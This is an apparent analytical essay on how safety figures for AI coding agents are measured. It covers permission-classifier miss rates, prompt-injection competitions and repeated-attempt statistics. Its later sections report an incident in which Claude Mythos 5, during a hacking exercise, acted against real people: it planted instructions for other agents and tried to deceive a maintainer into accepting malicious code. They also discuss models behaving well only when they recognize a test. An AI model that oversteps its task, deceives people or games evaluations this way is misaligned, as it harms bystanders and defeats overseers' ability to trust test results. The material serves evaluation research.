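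Anthropic published its first test results for auto mode in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It published a larger set in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that most individual and team subscribers would get auto mode by default. Two outside groups tested auto mode's classifier on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported their results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later reported theirs in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

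| What the test contained | Source | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Anthropic, first results | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic, first results | 5.7% |
| Out-of-scope actions on 128 vague tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% |
| 24 out-of-scope actions on the same tasks, newer version | Yang and colleagues | 54% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Anthropic, August | 11% |
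| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | Anthropic, August | 7% |
| 72 prompt injections, ten runs each | Anthropic, August | 0% |

The versions of auto mode differ somewhat between rows, but that explains little of the spread from 0% to 81%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the testers gave the system and what they counted as a failure.

On the vague tasks, the miss rate depends heavily on how a miss is defined. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to delete old files without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark's answer key allows only the user's own, so approving the deletion of a colleague's files counts as a miss. Yang and colleagues tested three companies' programming agents this way and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When they added the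 missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate on its 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%. Much of the original rate therefore measured how well the classifier could guess unstated rules. Wrong guesses are a real risk for people who write vague requests, but they have little to do with resisting an attacker. Ji and colleagues likewise describe their 81.0% as the result of a different workload, not a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%.

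These samples are also small and noisy. The 67% and 54% in the table come from separate runs of the classifier on the same 24 actions. It missed 13 in the first run, and 10 and 16 in two repeats. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

A classifier can also have a low miss rate because it blocks too much. When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus had refused to judge every one of the 197 cases that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, the number of legitimate actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

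To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these planted commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode beats asking people to approve every step, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. An average over fixed commands seems a reasonable way to measure whether the classifier is more careful than a tired user, because nobody was choosing the commands that the classifier was worst at.

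Anthropic also looked at real sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These percentages don't measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session.

The 7% miss rate comes from a test that was closer to adaptive. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is decent evidence that the fixes worked beyond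 the examples Anthropic had been shown. It doesn't show what would have happened if Apollo had then studied the new version and searched for new weaknesses. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, where few actions are so malicious.

### Zero of 720, and then ten of fifteen

The most striking of Anthropic's results is that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen them beforehand. The same attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without a permission check, so they weren't weak. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios either. Both results hold only with auto mode switched on.

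This zero is weaker evidence of the classifier's effectiveness than it seems. The other miss rates in the table start from a dangerous action that the agent has already proposed, whereas a prompt injection has to fool the agent first, and these rarely did. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. A check that stopped only half of the otherwise successful attacks would most likely have scored zero too. The result is encouraging about the whole system's resistance to these attacks, but that resistance comes mostly from the models.

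Anthropic discloses that the attacks were also fixed in advance and optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the test faced attacks designed for a different one. Such attacks are often much less effective against a new model, and an attacker who wants to hijack Opus 5 would develop attacks against it directly.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode whose three variants succeeded in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gives these as rates of 60% to 80%, but five runs per variant are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95% for 3 successes in 5 runs, and 28% to more than 99% for 4 in 5. If the variants are similar enough to pool, 10 successes in 15 runs give an interval of 38% to 88%. These results don't establish which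 variant works best, or whether the attack works half the time or nearly always.

But they are precise enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference from zero. Even the lowest of those bounds, 15%, is far above the upper bound of about 0.4% that 720 failures in a row would give if the runs were independent.

Both results can be correct because they describe different attacks. Trajectory Labs estimated an average over 72 scenarios it chose beforehand. Rehberger reported one attack, built for the current product, that he already knew could work. In the earlier example, the first result resembles B's record against the 99 attacks that fail, and the second resembles its record against the one that succeeds. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and found the same two-thirds success rate, its overall figure would have risen from 0% to only 0.9%,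 which most buyers would still consider excellent.

Rehberger's attack may not have been the kind that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first discussed it as a prompt injection but later agreed with a commenter that it was not a classic one. If it wasn't, the 72 scenarios weren't meant to cover attacks like it.

Rehberger's figures also have a selection problem. People report the attacks that work, and the 15 runs don't show how many ideas he tried first or how long the search took. The two-thirds rate estimates how often this attack succeeds now that it exists, not how often a skilled attacker starting from nothing would succeed. Rehberger calls the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

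According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that it relies on a best-effort classifier and is not a security guarantee. This reply is consistent with the August announcement, in which Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also doesn't invalidate the measurement of 0 of 720.

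## From a rate per attempt to the chance of at least one failure

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again, so an agent that resists almost every attempt may still fall to a patient attacker. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds, called success within $k$ attempts, is therefore

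$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure is 5% in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 138 attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. Attackers do worse than it predicts if the operator notices an early attempt and blocks them, or if the agent always reacts to the same text in the same way. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same $p$, which is doubtful when attempts target different scenarios.

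### Averaging first gives the wrong answer

Suppose an agent does ten kinds of work, and attacks succeed 5% of the time against one kind and never against the other nine. The average success rate is then 0.5%. Using that average, the formula predicts that after 100 attempts against each kind, at least one attack will have succeeded against 39% of them, rising to 99% after 1,000 attempts. The correct figure is about 10% in both cases, because 100 attempts are almost certain to include a success against the vulnerable kind, and attacks on the other nine never succeed.

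The correct method is to apply the formula to each scenario and average afterwards. If scenario $i$ has success rate $p_i$ and the mean of these rates is $\bar p$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The left side is the expected scenario coverage, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack has succeeded after $k$ attempts at each. For $k$ above 1, the two sides are equal only if all scenarios have the same rate. Otherwise coverage is lower, because a higher rate adds almost nothing in a scenario where an attack is already almost certain to succeed.

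An attacker who picks one of the ten kinds of work at random for each attempt has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but that figure is far too low for an attacker who can choose the weak kind. Averaging the rates before calculating this chance therefore overstates how many scenarios will have a successful attack and understates the risk in the weakest scenario.

### Three tests of the formula

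*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes an early test by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with planted instructions that had five goals, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom. They tried each attack 25 times. The Decoder reports a later test of Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections, with results for one, ten and 100 attempts.

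The third test comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes a three-week competition. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models by planting text in e-mails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of this. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. The attempts against it averaged about 324 per scenario.

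| Model tested | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted with equal $p$ | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | 0.5% | about 324 per scenario | 80% | 35% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row. In the first row, an attack with a 57% success rate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing all 25 attempts, so some of the attacks must have had a much lower rate. If a fifth of the attacks never worked and the others worked 71% of the time, the results would match both of CAISI's figures. Results also differed widely by goal. The agent often ran a malicious script but rarely completed the theft and ransom.

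In the benchmark, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, because the easy scenarios produce a failure first and the remaining attempts are mostly on the hard ones.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found the same slowdown in attempts to make chatbots answer 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests with a tiny $p$ kept failing after many attempts. The exception was a small Llama model, whose average fell faster because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

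If testers know roughly how $p$ varies, they can forecast the slowdown. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of $p$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $k$, the share of requests still unbroken is then approximately

$$C\,k^{-\alpha},$$

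where $C$ and $\alpha$ come from the fitted curve. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a $p$ close to zero. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

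Applying this to Opus 4.5's benchmark results gives a much less alarming forecast than the equal-$p$ formula. The share of scenarios left unbroken fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, a factor of 0.56. If it fell by the same factor over the next tenfold increase, 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of the scenarios. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and Feng and colleagues studied chatbots, not agents. They also caution that a fitted curve applies only to the requests and attack method it was fitted to.

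Their results give another reason not to rely on single attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text succeeded less often than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testers who compare attacks by their first-attempt rates may therefore misjudge which is the greater threat.

### Why only 13 scenarios fell

If $p$ were equal across scenarios and attempts were spread evenly, participants in the 2026 competition should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5. They broke fewer, which could be because $p$ varied between scenarios or because the number of attempts did. Participants chose which scenarios and anonymized models to attack, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. If most of the attempts on Opus went to a dozen scenarios, many of the others could have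 remained unbroken even with equal $p$.

Opus's failures do seem to have been concentrated in certain scenarios. About 60 of the 12,000 attempts against it (0.5%) succeeded, but when Dziemian and colleagues later collected up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, they ended up with only 44 for Opus. At least one scenario must therefore have had more than nine successes, whereas an even spread would have averaged fewer than two per scenario. We can't tell from these counts whether those scenarios were easier to attack or just attacked more often.

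The other 24 scenarios may also be breakable. If one of them withstood 324 independent attempts, then at the 95% confidence level its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, which is above Opus's average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns of a related problem: when no attempt has succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance of success within $k$ attempts is zero for every $k$ it can be calculated for, and its estimated standard error is also zero, so the result looks certain.

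Scenario coverage also depends heavily on how long people keep trying. In an earlier competition (Gray Swan, 2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded about 62,000 times. The success rate ranged from 1.47% for the most robust model to 6.49% for the least robust, but coverage was 100% for every model.

The most robust model in 2025, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, faced 110,089 attempts, or about 2,500 per scenario. That many attempts would break a scenario with a $p$ of 0.1% about 92% of the time. Opus 4.5 faced about an eighth as many per scenario, so its coverage of 35% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 100%. The scenarios also differed, and the 2026 competition usually required attackers to conceal what they had done.

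*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the earlier competition, reports that nearly all agents violated their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. This sounds much worse than a success rate of a few percent, but it comes from a different test, in which the researchers selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked and ran them against 19 models. One query was enough to cause a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and after ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. These figures apply to an attacker who already has an excellent collection of attacks.

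Newer models do better. In the December talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) called the 2025 results a complete failure of agent security but said that some recent models were making "incredible progress". On a Gray Swan prompt-injection test, according to The Decoder, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5.

Even the 2.0% could mean different things. If every scenario had the same $p$, it would be about 0.13% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 74%. If attempts always succeeded in 2% of the scenarios and never in the rest, 1,000 attempts would still succeed in only 2% of them. A buyer would need the results for each scenario, or for several values of $k$, to tell these cases apart.

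### Attempts that depend on one another

In the 2026 competition, the total number of successful attacks on each model grew almost in a straight line. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) takes this as a sign that more effort always produced more successful attacks. A constant $p$ would produce a straight line, since the expected number of successes in $k$ attempts is $kp$. But the line doesn't show that participants kept breaking new scenarios, because the successes could keep coming from the same few.

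It doesn't show that the attempts were independent either. The researchers removed exact duplicates but kept reworded versions of the same attack. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Successes against some models also became more frequent for a while, possibly because participants were reusing a method that had worked.

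When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. An attacker who already has such an attack can therefore expect a success rate of at least 50% per attempt, rather than 0.5%. At 50%, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is 99%.

How well an attack works on other models also depends on which model it was developed against. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way pattern.

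An attacker who practices on a weak model may make hundreds of attempts without getting much closer to breaking a strong one. A single attack that works on the strong model, however, may break many agents at once. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because only 44 attacks came from Opus. Participants also adapted successful attacks from one model to another during the competition, which may have made attacks seem more transferable than they are.

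### What counts as an attempt

The $k$ in the formula has to count the same kind of attempt that $p$ is based on. Participants in the 2026 competition could watch an agent respond before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all their chats but in 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions. Anyone who uses 12.8% as $p$ and a number of chats as $k$ will greatly overestimate the risk.

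For agents in use, $k$ should count only the attacks, not every input the agent reads. Dziemian points out that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, and argues that a 0.5% success rate is serious at that scale, but most of those inputs are ordinary messages. If an agent reads 10,000 messages a day and one is an attack with a 0.5% chance of success, it will be hijacked about once every 200 days. If 100 of the messages are attacks, each with the same 0.5% chance and independent of the others, the chance of at least one hijacking is 39% every day.

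Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as measures of a model's security in real use. Effort was uneven, and the organizers asked for extra filters to be switched off. Participants could also see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But participants had only one turn in each conversation, while a real attacker may have several.

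### When every run has to go well

An attacker needs only one success, but someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs every run to go well. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. The older, similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which suits programming tasks where a computer can check several answers and keep one that works.

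In a safety test, a run succeeds if the agent does nothing unsafe. If each run has a 90% chance of success and runs are independent, the chance that all five of five runs are safe is 59%, while the chance that at least one is safe is 99.999%. When every run contains an attack, pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs are safe, equals 100% minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts. Aleksandrov and colleagues report pass^k alongside the attack success rate.

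To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and calculate

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs were safe, four of the ten possible selections of three runs contain no unsafe one, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The testers then average over tasks.

For a given average success rate, variation in task difficulty raises pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, and lowers the chance that at least one does. GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight runs 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 25%, because some tasks were easy enough for it to complete nearly every time.

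*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 110 office tasks, five times each, with no attacker. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting about an employee's performance without revealing the subject on a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five runs on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The models would probably do better on typical office work, because the benchmark includes only tasks that an earlier model often failed.

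Astra's 27.3% is the share of tasks with at least one unsafe run, not the share of runs that were unsafe. There were 30 such tasks, so anywhere from 30 to 150 of its 550 runs could have been unsafe, or 5.5% to 27.3%. A single false alarm by the AI judge also makes a task fail. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe runs, about 14% of the tasks that an agent always handled safely would appear to contain a failure.

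If a task needs only one safe run to pass, Gemini's score rises to 46.4% and DeepSeek's to 51.8%, which reverses their order. Gemini was unsafe in all five runs on 53.6% of tasks and inconsistent, meaning safe in some runs and unsafe in others, on only 22.8%. DeepSeek was inconsistent on 42.7%. A few trial runs of each job would reveal most of the jobs that a company shouldn't give to Gemini. A job that went safely in the trial would be more likely to go wrong later with DeepSeek than with Gemini.

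## When an average rate does track risk

An average unsafe-action rate is sometimes all that a buyer needs. It is proportional to expected harm if six conditions hold:

1. The test situations resemble those of use, so that each kind of situation has the same weight in the test as in the agent's real work. A benchmark that drops the easy chores fails here.
2. The inputs do not depend on the agent's weaknesses. If the agent got worse at handling one kind of message, it would not start to receive more of them. An attacker who keeps only the attack that works violates this.
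3. Losses are of similar size. They are not if one failure misnames a file and another sends \$5,000 to a fraudster.
4. The agent behaves in tests as it does in use. Some agents may be careful only when they suspect a test.
5. The test has enough independent scenarios. Twenty-five scenarios that are really five scenarios reworded are too few.
6. The system has not changed since the test, and its developer has not trained it on the test. A new version of the model, or even a new setting, is enough to break this.

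The condition on losses is stricter than it needs to be. Let $p$ again be the chance of an unsafe action in a situation and $L$ the average loss. Taking averages over the agent's real mix of tasks, expected harm is

$$H = \bar p\,\bar L + \operatorname{Cov}(p, L).$$

If the covariance is zero, so that the agent is no more or less likely to fail where failures are expensive, the average rate times the average loss equals the expected loss per task, even when losses vary widely. In the earlier example of mail and payments, the covariance adds \$1.98 per task to the expected loss of agent A, which fails more often on payments, and subtracts \$1.98 from agent B's. This is why B is the better choice even though it makes almost five times as many mistakes.

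How many scenarios are enough depends on how much the agent's failure rate varies between them. With $n$ independent scenarios, $m$ runs of each, and a variance of $\tau^2$ between the scenarios' failure rates, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nm}}.$$

Running each scenario more times reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from which scenarios were sampled. Suppose an agent always fails in 4% of situations and never in the rest. A test with 25 scenarios then has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, whether the testers run each scenario five times or five thousand times. If the 25 scenarios are rewordings of only five, the standard error is about 8.8 points.

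Changing one setting can greatly change how often attacks on a model succeed. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's study of 15 models, Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. Attacks that ran over several turns of conversation succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on, so a customer who uses one setting can't rely on a rate measured with the other. Conley and Chang also cite a survey of 210 AI safety benchmarks, which found that a common fault was data contamination, where test material leaks into training data. A model trained on the test scenarios may score well on them without being safer elsewhere.

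### Accidents in ordinary work

Users don't normally phrase their requests to make the agent fail, so the inputs are independent of its weaknesses, and a company can arrange most of the other conditions itself. It could draw 300 tasks at random from last month's work, run the agent on copies of the real files, and have people check the results. Random selection weights each kind of task roughly by how often it occurs. If 12 of the 300 runs contain an unsafe action, the rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. Unlike an interval from a public benchmark, this one applies to the company's own work, so the company should expect about 40 of its next 1,000 tasks to involve an unsafe action.

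Public benchmarks satisfy fewer of the conditions. For example, Koc and colleagues selected chores partly for difficulty, so their average unsafe-action rate is probably higher than it would be on a typical day.

Losses are hard to estimate even from the company's own test. The checkers can record what each of the 12 failures would have cost, but a single expensive one may account for most of the total. If one task in 2,000 causes a ruinous loss, a sample of 300 has an 86% chance of including no such task. The mix of work may also change, because people who have seen an agent do well will probably give it harder and more valuable jobs.

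### Attackers who need a profit

Most Internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, and *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. Security advice often assumes that attackers find the weakest link, so that a user has to block every possible attack, but if that were true, nearly everyone online should have been robbed by now.

Florêncio and Herley argue that an attacker who targets everybody has to profit on average, so an attack that would be profitable only in particular cases isn't worth making. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Some people do have weak passwords, and the attacker could rob them profitably if they were easy to find. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defense, because a mass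 attacker has to overcome the combined effort of the whole population.

The argument can be put in one line. Let $c$ be the cost of trying an attack on one target, $G$ the gain from a success and $\bar p$ the average success rate over all targets. The attack pays only if

$$\bar p > \frac{c}{G}.$$

If finding a dog's name costs \$5 and opens one account in 1,000, each worth \$1,000, the attacker spends \$5 per target to earn \$1 on average. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes two ways to avoid this loss. The attacker can use a method whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of targets, or find an efficient way to pick out viable targets in a large population.

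For a mass attacker, an average is the relevant number. Someone who sends the same planted instruction to a million agents chose it before knowing which agents would read it, and the harm is roughly proportional to how often it works. But the relevant average is one method's success rate over many targets, whereas a benchmark usually reports an average over many methods, most of which no criminal may be using. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market, found that mass attackers rely on a fixed set of exploits and that a handful of software flaws account for most of the risk. A tester who wants to predict losses from mass attacks should therefore weight attacks by how widely they circulate.

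An agent's popularity matters too. Suppose an attack works on one agent 80% of the time and on nothing else. If 1% of all targets use that agent, the attack succeeds against 0.8% of targets, and an attacker may well prefer another method. If 60% use it, the attack succeeds against 48% of all targets, and attackers have a strong reason to look for it. The inputs an agent receives are therefore nearly independent of its weaknesses if the agent is rare, but not if it is dominant.

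The need for a profit may also protect agents less than it has protected people. If planting an instruction costs a tenth of a cent and a success brings in \$50, the attack breaks even at one success in 50,000. Even the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the March 2026 competition is 250 times that. (A contestant who tailors an attack will do better than a criminal who reuses one, so the comparison is generous to the criminal.)

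To check the theory against real prompt injection, we would need to know how many planted instructions are in circulation, how often agents obey them and how much attackers gain from each success. Contests measure only how often agents obey. Some attacks in the March competition worked on several models, however, so reusing an attack is technically possible.

A real case from July 2026 fits the economic argument badly. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an AI agent that was trying to solve a hacking exercise and planted instructions on the public Internet for other people's coding agents to read. The agent had no costs to recover and put sustained effort into very few targets. The investigators found no resulting harm. One unsuccessful case is weak evidence about criminals, but the economic argument applies only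 to attackers who count their costs, so it doesn't cover an agent like this one.

### A targeted attacker

An attacker who wants to rob one particular company will study its agent, so the inputs depend on the agent's weaknesses from the start. The condition on losses tends to fail as well. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many users they reach, with targeted attacks, which take effort for each user. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to choose victims worth more than average, which is possible only if wealth is visible and very concentrated.

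Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same agent. One of them has \$1 million within the agent's reach and the other 999 have \$500 each. A targeted attack costs \$2,000 to prepare and works half the time, so only the rich company is worth attacking. Averaged over all 1,000 companies, the success rate is 0.05% and the amount at stake is about \$1,500. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 75 cents per company. The true average is \$500 per company, because the rich company has an expected loss of \$500,000 and the others have none.

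The other 999 companies can ignore the targeted attacker in this example, but only because preparation is expensive. It is expensive mainly because a person has to do the research, such as finding out the name of someone's dog. If an AI model could do the same research for \$1, an even chance of \$500 would be well worth the cost.

### An agent that recognizes a test

The agent in the July 2026 case was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. For these runs, UK AISI had deliberately left the agents' Internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. In the worst of these runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

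| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is 8.2% over all runs and 21% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 count. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 11% to 35% if its 43 runs were independent. They weren't, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the exercise's scope to solve it. UK AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings, and the 21% figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

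A general security alarm caught the problem. No score would have revealed it, because the exercise measured skill and nobody had listed attacks on strangers among the outcomes to count.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had written of its own work just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Ten models then each carried on from there 225 times. In 42% of the 2,250 runs, the model continued the attack or prepared to. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications, and still did so in 3 of 25 when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

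When stopped at the same point and asked, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. A test made up of questions would therefore have scored it as safe in situations where it went on to attack. This is a good reason to count what agents do, but even those counts, when taken from tests, may not predict what agents do in real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to find out how common the behavior is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they didn't try.

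| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
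| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zero rates, GPT-5.5's deserves less trust. The model held back mostly because the attack looked difficult, so its rate could rise where attacking is easier. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text the model can handle before they were due to end.

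Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it may have recognized that it was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 60% to nearly zero comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about this.

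Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose an agent recognizes a share $a$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts unsafely at a rate $u$ whenever it sees no test. The measured rate is then

$$R = (1-a)\,u.$$

A measured rate of 1% could mean that $u$ is 1% and the agent never recognizes a test, or that $u$ is 50% and it recognizes 98% of them. If it recognizes every test, $R$ is zero whatever $u$ is. More runs don't distinguish these cases, and $a$ is hard to measure. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down.

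A model that believes its surroundings are fake can also behave worse than it would in real use, which makes the measured rate too high. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Astra's measured rate of 32% may therefore be higher than its rate would be on the real Internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

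Subtracting such runs from the score would be rash, because agents sometimes mistake reality for a simulation. Mythos 5 did so in July when it described the people it was targeting as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without Internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the Internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's internal use. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says that the situation isn't real.

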